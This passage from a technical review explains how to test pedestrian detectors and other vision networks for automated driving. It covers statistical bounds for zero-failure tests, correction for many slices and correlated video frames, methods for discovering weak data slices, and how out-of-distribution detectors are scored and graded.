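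CycleGAN-Turbo had to be trained on real day and night images from the same data set, so a team with no night images could not have used Hashemi and colleagues' method. They found that a large general-purpose image model with hand-written instructions was too unreliable for testing. Their method still saves work, because the night images used for training need no boxes and need not show the same places as the day images. But if a slice such as cyclists in snow is empty because images of it are rare, a team would first have to find enough of them to train a generator.

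The evidence is also limited to night. For rain and snow, the study checked the images statistically but didn't test whether they lead to the right choice of network, and the visible change was often just a darker sky. Hashemi and colleagues add that the generator has trouble removing daytime shadows. Generated images can expose a weakness, but a low error rate on them is weak evidence of a low error rate on real night images.

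### How many images a slice needs

Once a slice has images with reliable labels, the question is how much its error rate could differ from the one observed. The calculation is simplest when the detector makes no mistakes. If its true error rate in the slice is *p*, the chance that *n* independent images all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

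*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. To support an error rate below 1%, the detector must pass about 300 images without a failure. For 0.01% it takes about 30,000. *A Scenario Approach to Risk-Aware Safety-Critical System Verification* (2022) arrives at the same formula for robots and notes that the number does not depend on how complex the system is. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies it to fatal accidents per kilometre, where *p* is so small that the distances become enormous.

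A single passed image gives an upper bound of 95%, so the detector could still miss 19 out of 20 people in the slice. Three passed images, about as many as each pair gets in the Bosch example, lower the bound only to 63%, so passing all 21 of those tests would provide almost no information about error rates.

Real detectors do make mistakes, and each one raises the number of images needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper about testing trained control policies, lists the numbers for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. The same exact method, named after Clopper and Pearson, gives the numbers for 1% at 95% confidence:

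| Failures observed | Images for "below 5%", 90% confidence | Images for "below 1%", 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 299 |
| 1 | 77 | 473 |
| 2 | 105 | 628 |
| 3 | 132 | 773 |

The developer has to choose the number of images before testing. Adding images after each failure until the result happens to pass would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

Wrong labels further increase the number of images needed. If only 60% of the images labelled "in slice" belong there, 300 of them contain about 180 real members, and the developer needs 500 to make the claim that 300 correctly labelled images would support. This again assumes that label errors and detector errors are independent.

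The bound also applies only to the kind of images that the developer sampled. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes the usual simplification that every run has the same probability of failure. Images differ in difficulty, but random selection from the slice makes the calculation valid because every draw then has the same chance of being a hard image. If the 300 rainy-night images all show well-lit junctions, the 1% bound holds only for well-lit junctions.

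The same paper raises the possibility that developers have adjusted a system to pass a zero-failure test. This is easy with a pedestrian detector, because lowering the confidence threshold makes it report more boxes and so miss fewer people. A test that limits misses therefore needs to limit false detections too. Developers could also retrain the detector on its failures and repeat the test with the same images, but passing would then be weak evidence of robustness.

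### Claims about many slices at once

A 95% bound is wrong up to 5% of the time. If a developer calculates one for each of the Bosch example's 321 pairs, up to 16 could be wrong on average, and nobody knows which. To claim with 95% confidence that the error is below 1% in every pair, the developer can divide the permitted 5% among the pairs, which leaves 0.05/321, or about 0.016%, for each. The required number of failure-free images per pair is then

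*n* = ln(0.05/321) / ln(0.99) ≈ 872.

This method, the Bonferroni correction, remains valid when one image counts towards many pairs. A claim about all 321 pairs takes only about three times as many images per pair as a claim about one. No image can count towards more than one of 20 of these pairs, so at 872 images per pair the test set needs at least 20 × 872 = 17,440 images, which is large but not unreasonable. Rare pairs are the main obstacle. If one image in 10,000 shows a cyclist in falling snow, finding 872 of them takes nearly nine million independent images.

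The shares need not be equal. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) combines a bound on how often perception fails with a bound on how often obstacles appear, and notes that lower confidence in one bound can be balanced by higher confidence in the other. Similarly, a developer could give rare slices a larger share of the 5% and make up for it with extra images of common slices. The shares would have to be fixed before the developer sees the results.

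### Video frames are not independent

A car that films at 30 frames a second and has a pedestrian in view for four seconds records 120 images of the same person, in the same coat, against much the same background. If the detector finds the person in one frame, it will probably find them in the next. Treating these images as 120 independent tests would give an upper bound of 2.5% on the error rate, based on only one pedestrian.

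A common approximation for the effective number of images is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *m* is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames of the same person. With *m* = 120 and ρ = 0.5, the 120 frames are worth about two independent images. Taking every tenth frame saves computing time but adds no pedestrians.

Kelly and colleagues found correlations of only 0.09 to 0.20 within their families of four questions for the best 12 models. By the same formula, four such questions are equivalent to about two and a half to three independent ones. To calculate margins of error, they repeatedly drew whole families at random and recalculated the score each time. For driving data, the equivalent is to draw whole encounters or whole drives. This doesn't work when there are no failures, because every draw gives a perfect score and the margin of error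 comes out as zero. Kelly and colleagues therefore used a different formula for their perfect scores. A developer with no failures can be cautious and count each pedestrian once, as a pass only if the detector found the person in every frame that matters.

Sometimes even the pedestrian is too small a unit to treat as an independent sample. If all rainy-night images come from three evenings in one city, they share the same street lamps, kind of rain and camera condition. Three hundred pedestrians from those evenings are good evidence about the error on those evenings, but weaker evidence about the error on rainy nights in general.

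Label errors can also affect runs of consecutive frames. In *AnchorReasoning*, software keeps weather labels consistent over time and copies missing scenario labels from neighbouring frames. This removes isolated mistakes, but one wrong label may then spread through a sequence. Checking 60 labels by hand therefore gives much less evidence about label error if they come from four drives than if they come from 60. Similarly, a thousand night images generated from a thousand day photographs show the same streets and people, so a developer should not count them as new scenes.

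### Why the worst slice looks worse than it is

Developers naturally look at the slice with the highest measured error rate. That rate is biased upward, because a slice can rank worst through weakness, bad luck or both. Nine dimensions with two values each give 18 slices defined by one value and 144 defined by two, or 162 in all. If a detector had a true error rate of exactly 5% in each of 162 separate slices of 100 independent images, the worst slice would typically show 11 or 12 failures. Its measured error rate would be more than twice the average, even though its true error rate is the same as in every other slice.

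Gannamaneni and colleagues mostly count a slice as weak if its error is at least 1.5 times the average. In the imaginary test, about 21 of the 162 slices would meet that threshold by chance. The slices in their study overlap, which reduces this effect. The worst slices they report for pedestrians also contain 173 to 997 people each, so chance explains less of their higher error. Chance matters most for rare conditions, where slices are small and developers are most inclined to expect high error.

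The remedy is to measure the slice again on images that played no part in selecting it. A developer can split the test images in two, keeping all images from a drive in the same half, then look for the worst slices in one half and estimate their error rates in the other. In the imaginary test, the slice that had 12 failures would then have about five, while a slice that is really weak would still have a high error rate. The split leaves each slice with half as many images, so for the rarest slices the developer will usually have to collect new images instead.

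## Searching for weak slices that nobody listed

A coverage score counts only listed dimensions, so the pedestrian detector could miss half the people who carry umbrellas even with full coverage and a low error rate in every listed slice.

Researchers in medical imaging call this problem hidden stratification. A class contains subgroups that nobody has labelled, and the network does much worse on some of them than its average suggests. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network that looks for pneumothorax, air trapped around a lung, in chest X-rays. Given one random X-ray with the condition and one without, the network scored the X-ray with the condition higher 87% of the time. Doctors treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray, and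 80% of the positive test images showed one. The figure was 94% for positive images with a drain and 77% for those without. The network therefore did worse on images like those of untreated patients, who have no drain and whose lives are at risk.

The data set had no label for drains. A radiologist who looked through the network's misses noticed that many showed no drain, then labelled the test images for drains to check. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also wrote a fuller list of subgroups in advance and found that a network with 98.1% sensitivity for hip fractures detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones. But this works only for subgroups that the list's author thinks of. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the metadata developers already have doesn't always match clinically relevant failures either.

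A third approach used a standard clustering program to automatically sort the pneumothorax images into groups with similar features. Drains appeared in 17% of images in the high-error group and 84% of images in the low-error group. On limb X-rays, the same program hardly separated the known subgroups.

### Searching combinations of labels

Automated searches for weak slices, or slice discovery methods, mostly follow one of two strategies. One starts from labelled attributes and looks for combinations with a high error rate. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give each slice *S* the score

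α(*e*ₛ/*e* − 1) − (1 − α)(*n*/|*S*| − 1),

where *e*ₛ is the average error in the slice, *e* the average error overall, |*S*| the number of images in the slice and *n* the total. The left part rewards a high error rate, the right part penalises small slices, and α sets the balance.

In the earlier example of 10,000 pedestrians, the detector missed 340 people, 150 of them among the 500 pedestrians on rainy nights. That slice has 8.8 times the average error and a twentieth of the data. With α = 0.95, its score is 0.95 × 7.8 − 0.05 × 19, or about 6.5. With α = 0.7, the score is slightly negative, and SliceLine reports only slices with positive scores. At α = 0.5, the default in the published pseudocode, no slice can score above zero, because the formula reduces to *n*/(2|*S*|) × (the slice's share of all errors − 1), and that share cannot exceed 1. A developer who cares about rare conditions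 needs an α close to 1.

Pruning makes the search fast. The slice "night, rain and child" cannot contain more images or more misses than "night and rain". By default a slice must have at least 32 images and at least 1% of the data, so if "night and snow" has only 80 of 10,000 images, SliceLine drops it and every narrower slice inside it. SliceLine also prunes by misses. If children account for 20 of the 340 misses, then even a slice of the minimum size, 100 images, that contained all 20 would score only about −0.3 at α = 0.95, so no slice of children is worth checking. These limits never discard a slice that belongs in the results, so SliceLine finds the true top slices under its own score. However, the size limit also prevents it from finding a weakness confined to 80 images of cyclists in snow.

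Photographs don't come with a table of attributes, so *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a GPT model to create one. The model compares pairs of images to find how they differ, and separately lists what makes the task difficult, such as occlusion. It then labels every image. The search goes from single attributes to pairs and triples and drops slices with fewer than ten images, which made it 510 times as fast as checking every combination. It also discards a slice if the network does better on it than on the broader slice it came from. HiBug2 can also propose slices that are missing from the validation data, and image classifiers' performance fell by up to 64.6% on some of these.

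A language model may well list umbrellas when an engineer forgets them, but the search still cannot go beyond the model's list. Wrong labels also distort the error rates, just as they do for slices that people define.

### Searching for clusters of similar errors

The other strategy does not use attributes. It converts each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers from inside a neural network, and looks for regions where errors are concentrated. The Spotlight method searches the tested network's own features for dense regions of high loss, where loss measures how wrong an answer is.

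Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, use features from CLIP, the model that matches images with text. Domino assumes that the images come from several hidden groups, 60 in one of their examples. Group *k* has a share π*ₖ* of the images, a bell-shaped distribution *Nₖ* of feature vectors, and its own frequencies *Pₖ* of correct labels and predictions. The likelihood of an image with features *z*, correct label *y* and prediction *ŷ* is then proportional to

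Σ*ₖ* π*ₖ* · *Nₖ*(*z*) · *Pₖ*(*y*)^γ · *Pₖ*(*ŷ*)^γ.

Domino adjusts the groups until they make the observed images as likely as possible, then returns the groups whose labels and predictions differ most. If the weight γ is zero, it groups images only by appearance, and if γ is very large, it groups images with the same kind of error whatever they look like. Finally, Domino compares each group's features with those of many short phrases and uses the closest phrases to describe the group.

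Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino on a classifier that made 155 errors in recognising cars among 50,000 photographs. The slices it found included car interiors, racing cars and police vehicles, as well as one with no visible theme.

The choice of features strongly affects how well a search finds weak slices. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a paradox in searching a network's own features: training teaches the network to ignore irrelevant variation, so the search may not separate images that differ only in that variation, even if the variation causes errors. In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, features that link images with text outperformed the tested network's own features by 15 percentage points, which fits this explanation.

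### Grading a search on planted weaknesses

Nobody has a complete list of a real network's weak slices, so researchers test search methods on networks with weak slices they created deliberately. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a network to detect neckties, using celebrity photographs selected so that glasses and neckties mostly appeared together (a correlation of 0.8). Among people without a necktie, the network's accuracy was 99.1% overall but only 51.9% for those with glasses.

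The usual measure of success is precision@10. The search ranks the images in each slice it returns by how strongly they belong to that slice, and precision@10 is the share of the top ten that belong to the planted slice. If the search returns several slices, only the best match counts. Domino scored 100% in the necktie example. Precision@10 does not measure how much of the planted slice the search found, since ten images may be a small part of it.

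The benchmark dcbench contains 886 settings, each with a trained network and a planted slice. In correlation slices, a misleading link such as the one between glasses and neckties is broken. Rare slices had few training images, and noisy-label slices had many wrong training labels. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, report these values of precision@10:

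| Method | Correlation | Rare | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

MCSD is their own method. It links each image to its nearest neighbours in feature space and defines a slice's manifold compactness as the number of links inside the slice divided by its number of images. It then gives every image a weight *wᵢ* between 0 and 1 and maximises

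Σ *wᵢlᵢ* + λ Σ *wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ*,

where *lᵢ* is the network's loss on image *i*, and *qᵢⱼ* is 1 if image *j* is a near neighbour of image *i* and 0 otherwise. A cap on the sum of the weights limits the slice's size. Yu and colleagues also report that MCSD finds the most compact slices, but that is what it maximises, so precision@10 is the better evidence. Even for MCSD, between 39% and 53% of the top ten images lie outside the planted slice.

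MCSD needs only a loss for each image, so it also works for object detectors. On BDD100k driving scenes, it found a slice where a YOLOv7 detector's average precision for pedestrians was 53.8%, compared with 71.4% overall. The sampled images were all taken at night. That is a real weakness, but any list of operating conditions would already include time of day.

### Methods for object detectors

A detector may miss one of a dozen pedestrians in a street scene, and features of the whole image cannot separate that person from the others. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) therefore clusters individual misses and false detections, using features of the object's box and of a region twice its size. In one example, a car detector reports three barrels as a car, and the wider region shows that they are in a motorcycle's sidecar.

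*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from written hypotheses, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. A language model produces some of these from general knowledge and others from captions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, from 0 to 1. The hypothesis counts as a weak slice only if errors become more frequent as the score rises.

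To test GH-ESD, three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several existing networks and defined 21 weak slices for detection and 21 for segmentation. Annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices. GH-ESD reached a precision@10 of 0.73 on the detection slices, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. It also left far fewer slices for people to review, since it proposed 102 while HiBug2 proposed 3,666.

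These slices come from natural errors, a clear improvement on planted ones. But before scoring the methods, Zhang and colleagues replaced the networks' predictions with correct answers for all objects outside the defined slices. This removes errors that could divert a search, but it also prevents any method from getting credit for finding a weakness the three researchers overlooked. Hypotheses from general knowledge alone scored 0.62, while those from the data alone scored 0.21, so much of the method's success comes from the language model's ability to list hypotheses from general knowledge.

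*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, May 2026) looks inside the network for the causes of its errors. It requires a concept bottleneck model, a network that first predicts named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derives its answer from those alone. CB-SLICE clusters the errors by the concepts the network got wrong. The method therefore needs a good list of concepts, and developers cannot apply it to an ordinary pedestrian detector without first building a concept bottleneck model.

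Konforti and colleagues ran one of their tests on Waterbirds, an image set where water birds mostly appear in front of water and land birds in front of land. The weak slices are the birds on the wrong background. CB-SLICE reached a precision@10 of 0.78 or 0.83, depending on how the network was trained, and Domino reached 0.72 or 0.62. On an ordinary network Domino scored 0.53, whereas Zhang and colleagues list it at 1.00 on Waterbirds. The validation images probably explain much of this difference. Birds on the wrong background are common in the official validation set, which does not share the training set's link between bird and background. Konforti and colleagues instead drew validation images from the training data, where such birds are rare. If this explanation is right, a high benchmark score is weak evidence that a method can find weaknesses in rare conditions.

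### What a found slice is worth

A slice is only a set of images until someone states what they have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people do this correctly. They showed slices of 20 photographs to 15 computer science students, who wrote 180 hypotheses about where a network fails to detect objects such as trains or broccoli. The researchers then looked for other photographs that matched each hypothesis and found enough to test 136 of the hypotheses. A hypothesis counted as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

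| Source of the 20 photographs | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. So slice discovery can help, but more than a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong even with the better method. The 44 hypotheses that the researchers could not check may include many about rare conditions, which a safety engineer would most want to check.

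A hypothesis was no more likely to be correct when its slice looked coherent. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the hypothesis, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses from the two methods. Johnson and colleagues suggest, convincingly, that this is because the methods select errors, so a slice may show 20 missed pedestrians with umbrellas although the detector finds nearly everyone else who carries one. The three students who saw each slice all agreed on its meaning in only 25% of cases, and in 30% they gave three different answers. To test the umbrella hypothesis, a developer needs to collect new images of people with umbrellas, including those the detector finds, and measure the error on them.

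A slice can also be too broad to explain anything. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three search methods on the network that often failed to recognise people in hats:

| Method | Photographs in the top slice | Error rate in it | Share of all missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% |
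| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% |
| SVM FD | 2,642 | 43% | 24% |

Domino's slice contains nearly two thirds of the failures, and one visible property is unlikely to cause that many. Based on the human labels, people in hats account for only about 38% of the missed cases, so the slice must also include many failures that don't involve hats. A large γ could produce this mixture because it makes Domino group images more by error than by appearance.

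Gannamaneni and colleagues also found little overlap between these slices and the weakest combinations of labelled attributes. The slices may still reflect real weaknesses that the labelled attributes don't cover, which Gannamaneni and colleagues' own method cannot find. But a developer who can't tell what the images in a slice have in common doesn't know which images to collect.

A search that finds no weak slices is only weak evidence that none exist. Domino was the best method in Eyuboglu and colleagues' experiments, and it still missed more than 60% of the planted slices. Suppose half of all detectors have a weak slice, and the search misses 60% of these slices but never produces false positives. An empty result then lowers the probability that a detector has a weak slice only from 50% to about 38%.

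The miss rate for natural weaknesses is unknown. Planted slices follow an attribute that someone has already labelled, while a natural weakness may depend on several conditions at once or on one that nobody has named. A search also cannot measure errors on images missing from its data. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm or reject the hypothesis that detectors miss cars largely hidden by trees, because their data contained too few such cars.

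### When a new failure breaks a category

A confirmed weakness also shows that the list of dimensions was too coarse. *Testing Autonomous Systems with Believed Equivalence Refinement* (Cheng and Yan, 2021) describes what to do next, using an example in which experts expect a network to detect the vehicle ahead on any straight road in sunny weather. The network does so in every test until it misses a white vehicle on a sunny, straight road covered with snow.

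Let *c*(*x*) be the values of image *x* on all dimensions, *f*(*x*) the network's answer, and *v*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) the verdict on it, such as "correct" or "missed". The network shows believed equivalence on a test set if, for any two test images *x*₁ and *x*₂,

*c*(*x*₁) = *c*(*x*₂) implies *v*(*x*₁, *f*(*x*₁)) = *v*(*x*₂, *f*(*x*₂)).

Images with the same description must lead to the same verdict. This equivalence is only "believed" because it rests on the images tested so far, and one new image can disprove it.

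This definition is too strict for a real detector. If a detector misses 2% of the people in a slice at random, 100 images will include at least one miss 87% of the time, even if no subgroup in the slice is harder to detect than the rest. A developer would do better to split a category when the error rates of its parts clearly differ.

Cheng and Yan respond to a broken equivalence by changing the network if it is wrong, or refining the categories if they are too coarse. A missed vehicle usually calls for both. Retraining may fix the weakness, but unless snow-covered roads become a category, the next test set may not contain any, in which case nobody will know whether the retraining worked. Instead of retraining, the developer could exclude snow-covered roads from the operational design domain (ODD), but this also requires a way to describe them.

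A developer can refine the list by splitting an existing value, for example "dry weather" into "dry with a clear road" and "dry with a snow-covered road", or by adding a new dimension, such as "snow on the road" with the values "no" and "yes". Cheng and Yan prefer a new dimension for snow, which makes sense because snow can lie on the road in any weather. For the white vehicle, they would rather split the existing value for a vehicle ahead by colour.

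Either change lowers the coverage the developer has already claimed. The pedestrian detector's short list of five dimensions has 77 permitted pairs of values. Suppose the tests cover all of them, every test image shows a clear road, and the detector then misses a pedestrian on a snow-covered road. Adding road condition as a dimension, with the values clear and snow-covered, adds 28 pairs. The old images cover the 14 that involve a clear road, and the new image covers five of the 14 that involve snow. Pairwise coverage falls from 100% to 96 out of 105, or 91%, although the test set has grown.

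Two more well-chosen images would bring it back to 100%, though they are far too few to estimate an error rate.

Repeated splitting can also make the categories too fine to be useful. Cheng and Yan used a program to refine the categories for a small lane-keeping network with six numerical inputs. The program split an input's range whenever two tests in the same category produced different steering classes, such as "straight" and "left turn". After 80,000 tests, the inputs had 41, 22, 18, 15, 16 and 3 intervals, or about 11.7 million combinations. At most 0.7% of these combinations can contain a test, and believed equivalence holds automatically in any combination with fewer than two tests.

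## How out-of-distribution detectors score inputs and how the scores are graded

A test set cannot contain everything a car will encounter, so developers also run an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which raises an alarm when the familiarity score *S*(*x*) of an input *x* falls below a threshold. Researchers usually grade detectors by AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, so random scores give 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

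Most out-of-distribution detectors are small additions to a trained classification network. They could score each box that a pedestrian detector draws, but they would not score an unfamiliar object that has no box.

### Scores from the network's output

A classification network computes one number per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂, … into probabilities:

*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ).

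The simplest detector scores an input by the largest of these probabilities, on the assumption that a network is less confident on unfamiliar inputs. It needs only the logits. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, although they knew that the probabilities are misleading by themselves. Their network for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%, but real digits usually got even higher values, so the AUROC was still 90%.

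Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Suppose one image has the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials add up to 54.6 + 2.7 + 1 = 58.3, so the top probability is 54.6/58.3 = 0.936. A second image has the logits (1, −2, −3), each lower by 3. This divides every exponential by the same factor, and the top probability is again 0.936. The energy score keeps the difference:

*S*(*x*) = *T* · ln Σⱼ exp(*f*ⱼ/*T*),

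where the constant *T* is usually 1. It gives ln 58.3 = 4.07 for the first image and 1.07 for the second. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, who introduced the score, show a real pair like this. A network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave one of them a top probability of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Averaged over six OOD datasets, energy lowered FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%.

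Liu and colleagues argue that training raises this score for inputs like the training data. But adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes the score without changing the training loss, so the loss alone does not determine the score's level. This may partly explain why energy is so unreliable across networks. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, tested 11 networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Energy's AUROC ranged from 52.5%, hardly better than guessing, to 90.4%. It averaged 75.8%, compared with 82.0% for plain softmax.

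### Distances between features

Other detectors use the feature vector φ(*x*) from a late layer of the network, before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far it lies from the nearest class:

*S*(*x*) = −minₖ (φ(*x*) − μₖ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (φ(*x*) − μₖ).

Here μₖ is the average feature vector of class *k* in the training data, and *C* is a covariance matrix, which describes how widely the features spread around their class averages. The expression inside the minimum is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the deviation in each direction relative to the usual spread in that direction. If one feature normally varies by 3 and another by 1, a deviation of 3 in the first contributes 1 to the squared distance, and the same deviation in the second contributes 9.

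The method assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. At run time it needs the class averages and one matrix, which together hold about two million numbers for 1,000 classes and 1,024 features.

These assumptions fail for many networks. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared two networks on NINCO, a set of photographs outside ImageNet's classes. The network with 87.1% ImageNet accuracy had an FPR95 of 58.2%, while the one with 84.5% accuracy had an FPR95 of 31.3%. In the more accurate network, the length of the feature vectors varied far more than it would in bell-shaped clouds, and images with short vectors scored as familiar whatever they showed. Plain black images tend to have short vectors, which explains why some Mahalanobis detectors accept them. Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length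 before any other step, which consistently improved detection in tests on 44 networks.

Lee and Kang's own score, VarRatio, divides the variance of an image's distances to all the classes by the image's distance to the nearest class. A familiar image is close to one class and much farther from the others, so its score is high. VarRatio has no constant to tune, and it beat Mahalanobis++ on 16 of 17 networks.

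Nearest-neighbour detectors score an input *x* by the distance from φ(*x*) to the *k*-th nearest feature vector in the training data, as *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) describes. They make no assumption about the shape of a class, but they need memory to store the training features and time to search them. Storing 2,048 features for each of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes about 10 gigabytes at four bytes per number. The stored features may also expose private training data, according to *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers about 40 methods.

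### Training with sample outliers

If developers can retrain the network, they can show it examples of what to reject. Outlier exposure trains it to spread its probabilities evenly over the classes when it sees a sample outlier. Liu and colleagues instead train the energy score directly. They add this penalty to the usual training loss:

λ · [ mean of max(0, *a* − *S*(*x*))² over training images + mean of max(0, *S*(*x*) − *b*)² over outliers ].

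The penalty pushes the scores of familiar images above *a* and those of outliers below *b*, with *a* well above *b*. Liu and colleagues tried values from 15 to 27 for *a* and from 3 to 7 for *b*. The paper prints these two ranges swapped, which would not force the groups apart. With outliers from a huge collection of web images, average FPR95 on the CIFAR-10 tests fell from 33.0% to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for outlier exposure.

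The retrained network needs nothing extra at run time, but the method assumes that the sample outliers resemble those the system will encounter. In OpenOOD's tests on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, outlier exposure had the best AUROC, 88.3%, on OOD images that looked similar to CIFAR-100's, though one of those test sets resembled its training outliers. On images very different from CIFAR-100's, it reached 81.4%, and several methods trained without outliers scored higher.

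### Comparing images with words

Vision-language models such as CLIP place images and phrases in a shared space. For an image vector *h* and the vector *t* of a phrase, both of length 1, the similarity is

*a*(*x*, *t*) = exp(*h* · *t* / 0.01).

One detector, MCM, applies softmax to the input's similarities with the known class names and uses the highest probability as the score. NegLabel adds names of things outside the known classes and scores the input by the known names' share of the total similarity.

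Suppose a picture shows someone on an electric scooter, and the product *h* · *t* is 0.30 for "pedestrian", 0.27 for "cyclist" and 0.33 for "scooter rider". MCM considers only the first two and gives a familiarity score of 0.95. NegLabel gives 0.05 if "scooter rider" is on its list of negative names, but a score close to 1 if the list has only poor matches such as "waterfall".

Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, measured how much the list matters. They used 655 photographs that show none of ImageNet's classes, although more than half show a close relative of one. The figures are averages over eight vision-language models:

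| Negative names | FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None (best of seven other scores for each model) | 77.8% |
| 5,000 words from a general dictionary | 74.6% |
| About 19,600 lookalikes of known classes, listed by a language model | 58.6% |
| The correct names of the unfamiliar objects | 13.8% |

So the models can detect the difference if they are given the right word. A language model's list of unfamiliar objects is clearly useful, though a developer who could list every such object in advance would hardly need a detector. The method also requires running a second network in the car, and the eight models have between 150 million and 1.9 billion parameters.

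| Detector | Main assumption | Needed at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Confidence is lower on unfamiliar inputs | Logits |
| Energy | Logits are lower overall on unfamiliar inputs | Logits |
| Mahalanobis | Classes form bell-shaped clouds of equal shape | Class averages and one matrix |
| Nearest neighbours | Unfamiliar inputs lie far from all training features | Stored training features and a search |
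| Training with outliers | Sample outliers resemble later ones | Logits of a retrained network |
| Vision-language with negative names | The list includes something close to the unfamiliar object | A second network and a list of word vectors |

### Grading seven scores by hand

Suppose four in-distribution inputs score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, and three OOD inputs score 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. They form 12 pairs of one in-distribution and one OOD input, and a pair is correct if the in-distribution input scores higher. The three highest in-distribution scores each exceed all three OOD scores, which gives nine correct pairs, and 0.4 exceeds only 0.3, which gives one more. Ten of the 12 pairs are correct, so the AUROC is 0.83. A tie would count as half a correct pair. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs accepted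 against the share of OOD inputs accepted as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the share of correct pairs.

To accept at least 95% of four familiar inputs, the detector must accept all four, so the threshold is 0.4. At that threshold it also accepts two of the three OOD inputs, those scoring 0.6 and 0.5, so FPR95 is 2/3, or 67%. A detector can have a respectable AUROC and still accept most OOD inputs.

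The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPR, depends on which class counts as positive. Recall is the share of positives found so far, and precision is the share of inputs labelled positive that are actually positive. The area is usually estimated by ranking the inputs from most to least likely positive and averaging the precision at each positive. Suppose a detector ranks seven inputs, from most to least familiar, as three familiar, two OOD, one familiar and one OOD. If familiar inputs are positive, the precisions are 1, 1, 1 and 4/6, and AUPR is 0.92. If OOD inputs are positive, the ranking is reversed, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and AUPR is 0.81.

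*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports that papers differ in which class they treat as positive, and that some do not state their choice. The choice changes FPR95 but not AUROC. If OOD is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs rejected when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, catching all three OOD inputs means rejecting every input that scores 0.6 or lower, including one in four familiar inputs, so FPR95 is 25% instead of 67%.

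Current papers use both versions of FPR95. *MM++* (2026) sets the threshold τ so that *P*(*S*(*x*) ≥ τ) = 0.95 for in-distribution inputs, while OpenOOD v1.5 counts OOD inputs as positive. *AOE* (2026), a paper on training with outliers, lists an AUROC of 88.03% and an FPR95 of 48.17% for softmax on CIFAR-10. The AUROC matches OpenOOD's to the second decimal, so the FPR95 is presumably the share of in-distribution images rejected, not the share of OOD images accepted.

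### What AUROC hides

AUROC covers every threshold, including ones that would be impractical in a car, such as those that reject half of all familiar inputs. In Liu and colleagues' tests with a dataset of textures, switching from softmax to energy lowered AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2% but improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8%. Energy is therefore the better choice on that dataset for a developer who needs to accept 95% of familiar inputs. Methods with the same AUROC can also differ in FPR95. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) lists an average AUROC of 89.47% for both energy and ODIN, a refinement of softmax that also adjusts the input slightly. Their FPR95 values are 38.4% and 44.0%, respectively.

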